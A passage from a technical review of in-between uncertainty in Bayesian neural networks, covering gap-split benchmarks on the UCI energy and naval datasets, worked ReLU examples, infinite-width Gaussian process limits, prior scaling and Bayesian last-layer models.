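Ober and Rasmussen ran MAP networks with one hidden layer of 50 ReLUs on the same gap splits. They did this once with tuned settings and once with fixed settings that a practitioner might reasonably choose. Here are their scores on the two difficult datasets, next to those of Foong and colleagues:

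| MAP network, one hidden ReLU layer | Energy, standard | Energy, gap | Naval, standard | Naval, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foong and colleagues | −1.02 ± 0.05 | −67.81 ± 39.06 | 5.75 ± 0.05 | −885.51 ± 187.94 |
| Ober and Rasmussen, tuned | −0.87 ± 0.05 | −4.06 ± 1.27 | 5.19 ± 0.05 | −12.06 ± 4.98 |
| Ober and Rasmussen, untuned | −0.89 ± 0.08 | −238.97 ± 152.20 | 4.96 ± 0.03 | −271.04 ± 56.88 |

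On the energy dataset, the tuned and untuned networks' scores differ by 0.02 nats on the standard splits and by 235 nats on the gap splits. The standard score therefore doesn't show how differently the two networks perform in the gaps.

The size of the failure depends heavily on the fitted noise variance, and the predicted means explain less of the difference between the tuned and untuned networks. On energy's gap splits, the RMSE was 2.83 ± 0.99 with tuning and 3.97 ± 1.47 without. On naval's, it was 0.02 with tuning and 0.03 without. Working backwards from naval's gap scores gives a noise standard deviation of about 0.0035 for the tuned network and 0.0013 for the untuned one. On these rounded figures, naval's squared error differs by a factor of about 2 and its noise variance by a factor of about 7. Tuning could shorten training but not lengthen it. A shorter run gives the noise variance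 less time to shrink, which may explain part of the difference.

None of these networks has any in-between uncertainty, yet their scores on naval range from −12 to −886. A model could score even higher by using wide error bars everywhere. With a constant noise standard deviation of 0.03, the naval network would score about 2.1 nats on the gap splits instead of −885.51, if its error there is 0.03, even though its error bars would be no wider in the gap than at the data. Its score on the standard splits, however, would fall from 5.75 to about 2.6. A good gap score therefore means little unless the same method also does well on the standard splits.

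### How much weight the test can bear

The energy and naval datasets account for nearly all of the drop, so conclusions from the gap splits depend mostly on them. Foong and colleagues compared two Bayesian methods on all nine datasets and found a dramatic difference, but the methods performed comparably when energy and naval were excluded.

The standard errors on these two datasets are large, and their size gives a clue to what happened. Suppose that $k$ of the $n$ splits fail equally badly and the rest score near zero. If the standard error is the usual standard deviation across splits divided by $\sqrt n$, then its ratio to the size of the average score is

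$$\sqrt{\frac{n-k}{k\,(n-1)}}.$$

For energy's eight splits, this gives 1 if one split fails, 0.65 if two fail and 0.49 if three fail. The reported ratio is 39.06/67.81, or 0.58. The average of −67.81 therefore seems to come from two or three bad splits, and leaving out one of them could nearly halve it. On naval the ratio is only 0.21, so the failure must be spread over many of the splits. With averages this lopsided, scores for the individual splits would be more informative than a mean and a standard error. Ober and Rasmussen looked at individual splits to decide whether a poor average on these datasets was really a catastrophic failure.

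The 256 buildings in one of the energy dataset's gaps also provide much less evidence about whether the error bar was wide enough than 256 independent observations would, because they all depend on the same underlying function. If the fitted curve stays close to that function across the gap, most of the predictions will be good. Otherwise, many will be bad together. The splits also overlap, since each one reuses the same data in a different order.

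As with any log likelihood, a better gap score can also come from a better mean prediction. With the noise standard deviation at 0.00077, reducing the error on naval from 0.03 to 0.01 would cut the penalty from 760 nats to 84 without changing the uncertainty. This is realistic, because several of the other models that Ober and Rasmussen tested had an RMSE of 0.01 on naval.

The test is much better for detecting bad uncertainty estimates than for confirming good ones. A model whose typical error is dozens of times its error bar is badly overconfident. But a decent score could come from a mean prediction that happened to be accurate, a large constant noise variance, or a gap that was easy to interpolate across.

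### A good score from a poor posterior

In *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019) argue, as Deshpande and colleagues do, that a good test log likelihood does not show a good approximation of the posterior. Their example has a gap in the training data. They drew 80 training inputs from [−4, −1] and [1, 4], with outputs from the curve $0.1x^3$ plus noise, and tested on 200 inputs from all of [−4, 4]. As a reference they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method that draws weights from the exact posterior if run long enough. They compared it with probabilistic backpropagation, the faster approximation that Hernández-Lobato and Adams introduced.

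HMC and probabilistic backpropagation predicted the same mean. HMC's error bars widened in the gap, but probabilistic backpropagation's were far too narrow compared with the reference. Probabilistic backpropagation still had the better test log likelihood, −0.25 compared with −0.42 for HMC.

The true curve stays between −0.1 and 0.1 throughout the gap, so almost any smooth connection between the two sides is nearly right. The exact posterior includes functions that go well outside this range, because the prior allows them and the data don't rule them out. The test penalises this wider uncertainty because this particular curve happens to stay within a narrow range.

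The formula for the score may have contributed. Yao and colleagues average each network's log density over the posterior, whereas the usual score averages the density first and then takes the logarithm. With Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, their score equals that of the mean prediction minus $v/(2\sigma^2)$, where $v$ is the function variance. Between two methods with the same mean, the one with more function uncertainty therefore always scores lower, even if the mean is badly wrong. But the usual score can also be higher for a narrower error bar, as it was in the cubic problem when the guess was right.

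In Yao and colleagues' second regression problem, the ranking was reversed. The true curve, $-(1+x)\sin(1.2x)$, has a bend in the middle that is hard to guess from the two sides, and only 2 of the 82 training inputs were there. They chose this function so that its variation matched what one would expect under the prior. HMC scored −1.40 and probabilistic backpropagation scored −106.78. Intervals intended to contain 95% of the outputs contained 86% with HMC and 32% with probabilistic backpropagation.

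The narrow error bars worked better in the first example, so it is of little concern to someone who only needs good predictions on data like that test set. It is a problem for anyone who expects the same method to work in other gaps, because each gap contains only one true function and the score depends on how surprising that function happens to be.

### Gap tests in 2026

Random splits are still common. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) compares methods on 20 random 90/10 splits of the UCI datasets. Yang and colleagues use random 80/20 splits and warn that their results are not directly comparable with those in other publications, because scores can vary significantly with the split. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) plots error bars for the cubic problem, so readers can judge the gap by eye, and reports numerical scores for a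 range of UCI problems.

Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, use gap splits but score them differently. They study reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and can use uncertainty to decide what to try next. They made ten gap splits of each of eight UCI datasets. They also held back a tenth of the points in the outer two thirds as test points near the training data, for comparison.

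They then measured how well a method's function uncertainty separates these ordinary test points from badly predicted gap points, meaning those whose error exceeds 90% of the errors at the ordinary points. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen badly predicted gap point has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen ordinary point. AUROC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

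A model with the same uncertainty everywhere gets an AUROC of 0.5, whatever its noise variance, so it cannot score well by being uniformly vague. But AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainties, so error bars that are all ten times too narrow get the same score as correct ones. Diaz-Bone and colleagues also computed the correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error. The two measures ranked the methods differently, and the method that best recognised badly predicted gap points was not the best at predicting the size of the errors.

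#### Data with a known posterior

None of this gives the correct width of the error bar in a gap, because nobody knows the right prior for house prices or ship engines. One solution is to generate the outputs from a known prior. In a small test of this kind, Diaz-Bone and colleagues draw a function from a Gaussian process and observe it in three tight clusters of 50 points. The exact posterior of the same Gaussian process then gives the correct uncertainty between the clusters.

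Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, do this on a much larger scale. They keep the real inputs of 13 public datasets but replace the outputs with values from a randomly drawn function plus known noise. They draw the functions from three kinds of prior: Gaussian processes, sums of decision trees and small Bayesian neural networks. Combining the datasets and priors with four types of noise and two patterns of training coverage gives 312 tasks, each repeated with ten random seeds.

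Because they know the prior and the noise, they can compute the posterior that a perfectly informed observer would have after seeing the training data. At each input $x$, the target for function uncertainty is the expected squared error of the model's prediction $\hat f(x)$ under that posterior:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{ref}}[f(x)] + \big(m_{\text{ref}}(x) - \hat f(x)\big)^2,$$

where $m_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the mean of the reference posterior. The target covers every function that is still plausible, not only the one that generated the outputs. A model that happens to guess the true function in a gap gets no credit for being certain about it, which removes the problem in the first example of Yao and colleagues.

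Wizgall and colleagues scored 17 methods by the rank correlation between estimated and correct function uncertainty, where 1 means that a method ranks all inputs correctly. The averages ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. Noise estimates scored higher, at 0.42 to 0.86. Every method tracked the first term of the target more closely than the whole target, which makes sense because the spread of a model's own posterior doesn't include the error from a wrong prior or poor training.

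They also tested the popular shortcut of judging uncertainty by how well it detects unfamiliar inputs. They trained the methods on white wines and checked whether their uncertainty was higher for red ones. Most red wines are far from the white ones in chemical composition, and the methods ranked much as they had on the main benchmark. But the two rankings no longer agreed when the comparison was limited to red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, so a method that flags distant inputs is not necessarily good at recognising unfamiliar combinations of familiar values.

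Real data rarely allow such direct checks. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) attempts one for classification, using images that many people have labelled, so that the spread of the labels shows how much uncertainty is irreducible. Even with these labels, the true noise and function components are often hard to tell apart. On one of the datasets their correlation is 0.87, so an estimate of one would look like a good estimate of the other.

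With generated data, the correct answer depends on the chosen prior. Methods did somewhat better when the functions came from a prior like their own, although the best and worst methods were the same under all three priors. The networks used as priors had to be small to keep the computation feasible, which may have made their functions smoother than those of larger networks. The main scores are rank correlations over whole test sets, so they do not measure whether the error bars have the right width or how well a method does in gaps specifically.

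## What averaging over weights adds in a gap

Averaging over the posterior widens the error bar in a gap when networks that fit the data equally well disagree there. We can see how this happens in a network with a single hidden unit, which is small enough to work out by hand.

### One kink that is free to move

Take the function

$$f(x) = w\,\max(0,\; x - k),$$

which is zero to the left of its kink at $k$ and a straight line with slope $w$ to the right. Suppose it has to pass exactly through the points (−1, 0) and (1, 1). The first point requires $k \ge -1$, because the line must not have started to rise yet. The second requires $w(1-k) = 1$. So

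$$w = \frac{1}{1-k}, \qquad f(x) = \frac{\max(0,\, x-k)}{1-k}.$$

The kink's position $k$ determines the slope, but any $k$ from −1 to just below 1 fits both points perfectly. With $k = -1$, the function is a straight line between the two points and equals 0.5 at $x = 0$. With $k = 0.5$, it stays at zero until $x = 0.5$ and then climbs with slope 2.

Now let $k$ be uniform on [−1, 0.5], with density 2/3. At $x = 0$ the function equals $-k/(1-k)$ if the kink is to the left of zero, and 0 otherwise. Its first two moments are

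$$E[f(0)] = \tfrac23\int_{-1}^{0}\frac{-k}{1-k}\,dk = \tfrac23(1-\ln 2) \approx 0.205,$$

$$E[f(0)^2] = \tfrac23\int_{-1}^{0}\frac{k^2}{(1-k)^2}\,dk = \tfrac23\left(\tfrac32 - 2\ln 2\right) \approx 0.076.$$

The standard deviation is therefore $\sqrt{0.076 - 0.205^2} \approx 0.18$. The same calculation at other inputs gives:

| $x$ | Mean of $f(x)$ | Standard deviation of $f(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 |
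| −1 (data) | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| 1 (data) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 0.38 |

The uncertainty is zero at both data points and peaks at about 0.22 near $x = 0.3$. To the right of the data, it grows in proportion to the distance from $x = 1$.

To the left of the data, however, the model is completely certain, without justification, that the function is zero. This happens because a single unit that opens to the right outputs zero there, and averaging over weights only covers functions that the network can represent.

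Averaging also changes the prediction. Among all the perfect fits, a penalty on $w$ alone selects the one with the smallest slope, 0.5, which puts the kink at −1 and predicts 0.5 at $x = 0$. All the other fits predict less there, so the penalised point estimate in this example is at the top of the plausible range. The average prediction of those other fits is 0.20.

### Weights that compensate for each other

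Foong and colleagues analyse a network with two ReLUs in an appendix to *'In-Between' Uncertainty*. Its data consist of many observations at one point $(x_1, y_1)$ and many at another, $(x_2, y_2)$, which is further right and higher up. Both units slope upwards. If $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the kinks, $s_1$ and $s_2$ the slopes that the units add, and $b$ the output bias, then a network with both kinks between the two points fits the data when

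$$b \approx y_1, \qquad s_1(x_2 - k_1) + s_2(x_2 - k_2) + b \approx y_2.$$

Once $b$ is set, one equation constrains four quantities, so three of them are free. (The network actually has six weights besides $b$, but doubling a unit's input weight and bias while halving its output weight leaves the function as it was. That kind of freedom adds nothing to the uncertainty of a prediction.)

Take the data points (−1, 0) and (1, 1) again, with $b = 0$, kinks at −0.5 and 0.5, and both slopes equal to 0.5. This network outputs 0.25 at $x = 0$ and fits the data. Moving the second kink from 0.5 to 0 raises the output at $x = 1$ from 1 to 1.25, which spoils the fit. There are several ways to repair it:

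- Halving the second slope restores the fit. The output at $x = 0$ is still 0.25, but at $x = 0.5$ it rises from 0.5 to 0.625.
- Moving the first kink to 0 as well also restores the fit. The output at $x = 0$ falls to 0.

Changing one weight alone would ruin the fit at $x_2$. Other weights can change to restore it, and each way of doing so gives a different function in the gap. When Foong and colleagues sampled such networks with HMC, the kinks moved from sample to sample while the curves kept passing through the data. A distribution over weights can be uncertain in the gap and accurate at the data only if the weights vary together, which rules out distributions where they are independent.

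The tent from the cubic problem shows the cancellation in numbers. Its three units have kinks at −2, 0 and 2 and output weights $c$, $-2c$ and $c$, where $c$ has standard deviation $\tau$. The variance of a weighted sum of units is

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big[\sum_i a_i\, r_i(x)\Big] = \sum_i \operatorname{Var}[a_i]\, r_i(x)^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} \operatorname{Cov}[a_i, a_j]\, r_i(x)\, r_j(x).$$

At $x = 4$, where there are data, the three units output 6, 4 and 2. The variance terms add up to $104\tau^2$, but the negative covariance terms add up to $-104\tau^2$ and cancel them, so the function's variance is zero. At $x = 0$, only the first unit is active, with an output of 2. No covariance terms offset its variance there, so the function's variance is $4\tau^2$.

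The kinks are fixed in this example, so in-between uncertainty doesn't require movable kinks. Foong and colleagues confirmed this with a trained ReLU network. They fixed its input weights at their maximum-likelihood values and gave the output weights an exact Gaussian posterior with all covariances. The variance still rose between the two clusters of data.

### MacKay's covariance matrix and Neal's infinite networks

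In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, MacKay (1992) derived error bars for a network's weights and outputs from a Gaussian approximation to the posterior. According to Foong and colleagues, he noted that the Gaussian needed a full covariance matrix for the uncertainty to grow away from the data, but didn't explain in detail why. The tent calculation gives one reason. However, even a network with one input and 50 hidden units has 151 weights and biases, and their covariance matrix has 11,476 distinct entries. The matrix grows with the square of the number of weights, so modern networks need approximations to it.

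Neal took two approaches to the same problem. One was to sample from the posterior with HMC, which avoids the Gaussian approximation but is slow. The other, in a technical report (Neal, 1994), was to study what happens to the prior as the number of hidden units goes to infinity. This work also went into Neal's thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*.

The argument for one hidden layer is short. Give each of the $H$ output weights an independent Gaussian prior with variance $\sigma_w^2/H$. The output at any input is then a sum of $H$ independent random terms, each of which shrinks as $H$ grows. By the central limit theorem the sum becomes Gaussian, and the same holds jointly for any finite set of inputs. So the prior over functions becomes a Gaussian process. With an output bias of variance $\sigma_b^2$, the kernel is

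$$k(x, x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, E\big[r(a(x))\, r(a(x'))\big],$$

where $a(x)$ is the input to one randomly drawn hidden unit. Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, states the condition that the hyperparameters, such as $\sigma_w$, must be fixed. If they are uncertain, the limit is a mixture of Gaussian processes.

Neal concluded that someone who uses such priors doesn't need to keep a network small to avoid overfitting. The type of hidden unit and the prior on its input weights determine whether the random functions are smooth or as jagged as Brownian motion (the continuous version of a random walk).

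### Two references that agree

A two-unit example can't show that ordinary Bayesian networks become less certain in a gap, and this is hard to check because nobody can compute their exact posterior. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference*, Foong and colleagues therefore used two references: HMC on a network with a hidden layer of 50 ReLUs, and the Gaussian process that this network would become at infinite width. Each data point had two inputs, and the points formed two clusters, centred on (−1, −1) and (1, 1).

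The two sets of predictions were almost indistinguishable. In both, the standard deviation of the function was much larger near the origin than at the clusters. HMC uses the right network but may not have run for long enough, and the Gaussian process gives exact predictions, but for a network with infinitely many units. The agreement is good evidence that neither weakness mattered much here, because the two are unrelated and either one would probably have made the predictions differ.

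They also compared the function's standard deviation under HMC and the Gaussian process at 300 points on a line through both clusters. The results agreed closely for networks with one or two hidden layers. For deeper networks they used only the Gaussian process, because they could not be confident that HMC would converge.

The result also appears with tanh units instead of ReLUs. In the earlier paper, Foong and colleagues ran HMC on a network with 50 tanh units, trained on two separated stretches of a noisy sine wave. The error bars were narrow on both stretches and wider between them. The result also extends beyond one or two inputs. In a further test with five inputs and randomly placed clusters, the Gaussian process was again less certain between the clusters, although this test had no HMC run for comparison.

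These small, artificial problems with little noise show that an ordinary one-layer network with an ordinary prior can have in-between uncertainty. If an approximation to the same posterior has none, the error comes from the approximation. The problems don't show how wide the error bars should be on real data.

### Should a model be less sure in a gap?

It seems obvious that a good model should be less certain where it has no data. But Bayesian linear regression, which also averages over its weights exactly, does the opposite. Fit a line $a + bx$ with broad priors to $N$ points with mean input $\bar x$. The function variance is

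$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x)] = \sigma^2\left[\frac1N + \frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{\sum_n (x_n - \bar x)^2}\right].$$

The function's standard deviation is smallest at the mean of the inputs, which can easily be in a gap. With 100 inputs spread evenly over [−4, −2] and [2, 4] and a noise variance of 9, the standard deviation is 0.30 in the middle of the gap ($x = 0$), 0.42 at $x = 3$ and 0.49 at $x = 4$.

If the true function is a straight line, this is correct. Points on both sides fix the line's height in the middle very well, and the slope error matters more towards the ends. If the true function is instead a line plus the detour $5\max(4 - x^2, 0)$, the data are the same, but the prediction at $x = 0$ is wrong by about 20, while the function's standard deviation there is still only 0.30.

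Foong and colleagues raise linear regression as an objection to their own argument. They reason that low variance between clusters isn't a fault in itself, so they first had to show that exact inference in a neural network behaves differently from linear regression. They criticize the approximations for missing a feature of the exact posterior, and this criticism doesn't depend on every good model having that feature.

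A Gaussian process can also have little uncertainty in a gap. If its kernel makes the function repeat exactly every 24 hours, accurate measurements at noon on Monday and Wednesday leave almost no uncertainty about noon on Tuesday, even if the sensor was off all Tuesday. Such low uncertainty is usually unjustified unless the function really does repeat.

So whether a model should be less certain in a gap depends on the prior, which describes what the function could plausibly do there. If the true function is a random draw from the prior and the noise model is correct, the exact posterior's 90% intervals contain the function 90% of the time on average, both in the gap and elsewhere. This guarantee doesn't extend to functions from other sources. In most practical regression problems, it is reasonable to assume that the function can bend where there are no data, and a prior that allows this produces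 in-between uncertainty.

Bayesian neural networks place priors on weights, but few people have beliefs about what values the weights should take. Wild, Hu and Sejdinovic (2022) argue in *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* that it is hard to tell what such a prior assumes about functions, or to add what one does know about them. A kernel, by contrast, can directly encode the assumption that a function is smooth or periodic.

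### How the prior sets the width

The one-unit network already shows the effect of a prior on weights. The uniform distribution for $k$ was a convenience. Suppose instead that the uniform distribution is only the prior for $k$, and that $w$ has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $\alpha$. For nearly noiseless data, the posterior density of $k$ is then proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-k}\,\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\alpha(1-k)^2}\right).$$

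The exponential is the prior density of the slope the fit requires. The factor in front appears because the slopes that keep $f(1)$ within a small tolerance of 1 span a range whose width is proportional to $1/(1-k)$.

With a very large $\alpha$, the function's value at $x = 0$ has a mean of 0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.17. With $\alpha = 0.1$, steep slopes become implausible and the kink moves towards −1. The mean rises to 0.38 and the standard deviation falls to 0.10. Every function in both posteriors fits the two data points exactly.

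#### Unit priors in deep networks

In larger networks, the prior's scale can be wrong by a much larger factor. A common choice is to give every weight and bias a standard normal prior, whatever the size of the network. Foong and colleagues report that with four hidden layers of 50 units, this gives the output at the origin a prior standard deviation of around 1,000, which is far too large if the training outputs have been rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual.

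It is easy to see where a number of that size comes from. A ReLU passes on half of the mean square of its input, since it removes the negative half of a symmetric distribution. If $q$ is the variance at the input to one layer's units, the variance at the next layer is

$$1 + 50 \times \frac{q}{2} = 1 + 25q.$$

At the origin the first layer receives only its biases, so $q$ starts at 1 and then grows about 25-fold with each layer. Scaling the prior variance of each weight to $2/H$, where $H$ is the number of inputs to its layer, changes the rule to $1 + q$. The prior standard deviations of the output at the origin are then:

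| Hidden layers of 50 ReLUs | Unit priors | Weight variance $2/H$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 25.5 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 128 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 638 | 2.2 |

Width, like depth, affects the prior standard deviation of the network's output. With unit priors, one hidden layer of 5,000 units gives a standard deviation of 50 at the origin. The scaled prior keeps it at 1.4, which is why an infinite-width limit exists.

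#### From the prior to the gap

Multiplying the prior standard deviations of the output weights and output bias by $s$ makes every function drawn from the prior $s$ times as large, so the kernel of the infinite-width network is multiplied by $s^2$. When the noise is negligible, the posterior variance of the function grows by the same factor at every input. The factor cancels in the mean prediction, $k_*^\top K^{-1} y$, where $y$ holds the training outputs. Two priors that differ by a factor of 10 in these standard deviations therefore give the same mean prediction at every input and fit the data equally well, but one gives error bars in the gap that are 10 times as wide.

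The uncertainty in the gap also depends on the prior over the earlier weights. For a network with one hidden layer, Foong and colleagues used weight priors with variance $\sigma_w^2/H$ and tried both $\sigma_w = 4$ and $\sigma_w = \sqrt2$. If each of their two clusters were replaced by a single noiseless observation at its centre, the infinite-width formula would give a standard deviation at the origin of 2.3 for $\sigma_w = 4$ and 0.57 for $\sigma_w = \sqrt2$. A whole cluster of points would also constrain the function's slope there, which would reduce both numbers.

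Besides its scale, the smoothness of the prior determines how fast uncertainty grows with the width of the gap. Let $L$ be that width, and suppose that accurate data reach right up to both edges. If the prior on functions is Brownian motion with variance $s^2$ per unit of distance, the standard deviation in the middle of the gap is $s\sqrt{L/4}$. If the slope follows Brownian motion instead, which is the limit for many ReLUs with evenly spread kinks, the data fix both the height and the slope at each edge. The standard deviation in the middle is then

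$$s\sqrt{\frac{L^3}{192}}.$$

Doubling the width of the gap multiplies the uncertainty by 1.4 in the first case and by 2.8 in the second.

An unreasonable prior can still give reasonable error bars in practice. Foong and colleagues point out that a prior that is far too wide could combine with a poor approximation to produce useful uncertainty estimates, but these would have little to do with the exact posterior. This makes it hard to judge a prior by the results of an approximate method, or to judge the method without a sensible prior.

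#### Can the data choose the prior?

MacKay proposed comparing models by their marginal likelihood, which he called the *evidence*. It automatically penalises models that are too flexible, and MacKay found that it correlated well with performance on new data when the model suited the problem. The same quantity can set the scale of a prior. For a Gaussian process with negligible noise, the value of $s^2$ with the highest marginal likelihood is

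$$\hat s^2 = \frac1N\, y^\top K^{-1} y,$$

where $K$ is the kernel matrix for $s = 1$. If the rest of the kernel is right, 100 observations determine $s$ to within about 7%, and with it the width of the error bar in the gap.

In the one-weight model of the cubic problem, the data can't determine $\tau$. The tent is zero at every training input, so the marginal likelihood is the same for every value of $\tau$. The Gaussian process uses one scale for the whole function, so its data can determine the uncertainty in the gap, but only because the prior assumes that the function varies there as it does near the observations.

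## Bayesian treatment of the last layer only

Averaging over all of a network's weights has no closed form. A *Bayesian last layer*, also called a *neural linear model*, averages over only the output weights. This average has a closed form because the network's output depends linearly on those weights. Ordinary training fixes all the earlier weights, and Bayesian linear regression then gives the exact posterior of the output weights. According to Lorsung's *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021), the model dates from 2010, and Snoek and colleagues reintroduced it in 2015 for Bayesian optimisation on datasets too large for a Gaussian process.

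### Linear regression on learned features

Let $\phi(x)$ be the outputs of the last hidden layer at input $x$, plus a constant 1 for the output bias. These $M$ numbers are the *features*. With 50 units in the layer, $M = 51$. Stack the features of the $N$ training points into an $N \times M$ matrix $\Phi$. The model is

$$Y = \Phi w + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad w \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \alpha I).$$

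The log posterior of the output weights $w$ is

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert Y - \Phi w\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert w\rVert^2 + \text{const}.$$

This is quadratic in $w$, so the posterior is exactly Gaussian. Its curvature gives the covariance $V$ and its peak gives the mean $\bar w$:

$$V^{-1} = \frac1\alpha I + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Phi^\top\Phi, \qquad \bar w = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} V \Phi^\top Y.$$

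The predictive distribution at a new input $x_*$ is then

$$\mathcal{N}\big(y_*;\; \bar w^\top \phi(x_*),\; \sigma^2 + \phi(x_*)^\top V \phi(x_*)\big).$$

The mean $\bar w$ is also the weight-decay solution for the output weights. Averaging over these weights therefore widens the error bar without changing the prediction, if the features, $\sigma^2$ and $\alpha$ stay the same. The outputs $Y$ don't appear in $V$, so the added width depends only on the features, the training inputs, $\sigma^2$ and $\alpha$.

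The calculation is fast. For a fixed width, building $\Phi^\top\Phi$ takes time proportional to $N$, and inverting an $M \times M$ matrix takes time proportional to $M^3$. An exact Gaussian process takes time proportional to $N^3$.

### When the error bar widens in a gap

Write $\Phi^\top\Phi$ in terms of its eigenvectors $u_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. Each $u_i$ is a weighted combination of features, and $\lambda_i$ is the sum of that combination's squared values over the training points. The function variance becomes

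$$\phi(x)^\top V \phi(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \alpha\lambda_i}\,\big(u_i^\top\phi(x)\big)^2.$$

A combination of features that is large at many training points has a small variance, about $\sigma^2/\lambda_i$, while one that is zero at every training point keeps its full prior variance $\alpha$. The error bar widens in a gap only if $\phi(x)$ there has a substantial component along combinations that the data determined poorly or not at all.

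The tent from the cubic problem is such a combination. It combines three ReLU features, with kinks at −2, 0 and 2, using the coefficients $(1, -2, 1)/\sqrt6$, and it is zero at every training input. At $x = 0$ the features are $(2, 0, 0)$, so the tent contributes $\alpha\,(2/\sqrt6)^2 = 2\alpha/3$ to the variance. With $\alpha = 24$ this is 16, which gives the standard deviation of 4 in the earlier example.

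Now suppose that none of the features has a kink between −2 and 2. Every feature is then a straight line across the gap, so

$$f(0) = \tfrac12\big(f(-2) + f(2)\big)$$

for every setting of the output weights. The standard deviation at 0 can't exceed the average of those at the two edges, and the model has no in-between uncertainty, whatever the prior variance. More generally, with ReLUs and a single input, $\phi(x)$ moves along a straight line between neighbouring kinks, and $\sqrt{\phi(x)^\top V\phi(x)}$ is a convex function along any straight line. It can therefore peak inside the gap only at a kink.

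Even if the posterior over the output weights is exact, the error bar in the gap between training regions can be far too narrow. Whether it is depends on the features that the earlier layers compute in the gap, where they had no training data.

### Features from MAP training

The simplest method is to train the whole network by MAP, then discard the output weights and keep the other weights. Ober and Rasmussen do this, then draw 200 samples of the noise variance and the prior variances in proportion to their marginal likelihood, instead of fixing them.

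They point out that nothing in MAP training favors features that are useful for uncertainty away from the data. In *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks*, Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues (2020) go further and argue that weight decay actively removes such features. A feature that varies only in the gap increases the penalty without improving the fit. Halving its height there would cut its contribution to the variance to a quarter, without changing any training or validation score.

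One experiment compared networks trained with and without a strong penalty on a problem with a gap in the training data. With the penalty, functions drawn from the prior over the output weights showed no variation in the gap, and the posterior was almost as certain there as at the data. Without the penalty, the plotted network had good uncertainty in the gap, but this was luck, because most other random starts did not. Narrow, shallow networks failed consistently, and larger ones succeeded occasionally. The two plotted networks had nearly the same test log likelihood, with the overconfident one very slightly ahead, so tuning on validation data could easily have selected the overconfident one.

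On the cubic problem, Ober and Rasmussen were surprised that the two-layer model with a Bayesian last layer seemed to perform worse in the gap than the plain MAP network, although it did better at the outer edges. The term $\phi^\top V\phi$ can only widen an error bar, so if the bars in the gap were narrower, the resampled noise variance must have been smaller than the MAP value.

### Features from the marginal likelihood

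Their other recipe treats the earlier weights the way a Gaussian process treats the settings of its kernel. With the output weights integrated out, the training outputs have covariance $C = \sigma^2 I + \alpha\Phi\Phi^\top$, and the log marginal likelihood is

$$\log p(Y \mid X) = -\tfrac12 Y^\top C^{-1} Y - \tfrac12\log|C| - \tfrac N2\log 2\pi.$$

Ober and Rasmussen maximise this, minus an $L_2$ penalty on the earlier weights and biases, with respect to the earlier weights and the variances. They call the resulting model the *regularised* neural linear model. The hope was that features trained together with the Bayesian layer would suit it better than features trained for a point estimate.

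Here are the results on naval, with average test log likelihoods ± one standard error:

| How the features were learned | Hidden layers | Standard splits | Gap splits | RMSE in gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 1 | 6.31 ± 0.04 | −7.43 ± 3.87 | 0.02 |
| MAP | 2 | 6.65 ± 0.04 | −41.73 ± 14.80 | 0.03 |
| Regularised marginal likelihood | 1 | 8.24 ± 0.04 | −716.29 ± 516.48 | 0.01 |
| Regularised marginal likelihood | 2 | 8.58 ± 0.03 | −12,294.53 ± 7,478.34 | 0.01 |

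The plain MAP networks scored −12.06 and −61.22 on the same gaps, so a Bayesian last layer on MAP features cut the loss by about a third. Without tuning, it helped even less, with a two-layer score of −487.50 compared with −511.37 for plain MAP.

The regularised models have the best standard scores in the table and the smallest errors in the gaps, but by far the worst gap scores. The pattern is the same on Energy, where the two-layer regularised model scored −0.69 on the standard splits and −95.79 ± 51.96 on the gap splits, compared with −0.71 and −5.89 ± 2.43 with MAP features.

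### Why the regularised model collapses

Ober and Rasmussen attribute the problem to the number of hyperparameters. A typical Gaussian process kernel has only a few, whereas here every weight and bias before the output layer is a hyperparameter. On the energy dataset, which has eight inputs, a network with one hidden layer has 450 of them and a network with two has 3,000, while a gap split leaves only 512 buildings for training.

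The marginal likelihood averages over the 51 output weights, which guards against overfitting by them but not by the other 3,000 weights. If the earlier weights adapt until some combination of features reproduces the training outputs exactly, noise included, the marginal likelihood has no maximum. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the term $-\tfrac12 Y^\top C^{-1}Y$ stays bounded while $-\tfrac12\log|C|$ grows like $-(N - M)\log\sigma$, so every halving of $\sigma$ adds about $461 \times \log 2$, or 320 nats, to the log marginal likelihood. Only the penalty on the earlier weights prevents this.

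Scores can depend heavily on that penalty. On the standard splits of the wine dataset, the two-layer regularised model scored −0.98 with a tuned penalty and −194.96 ± 13.60 with a default one.

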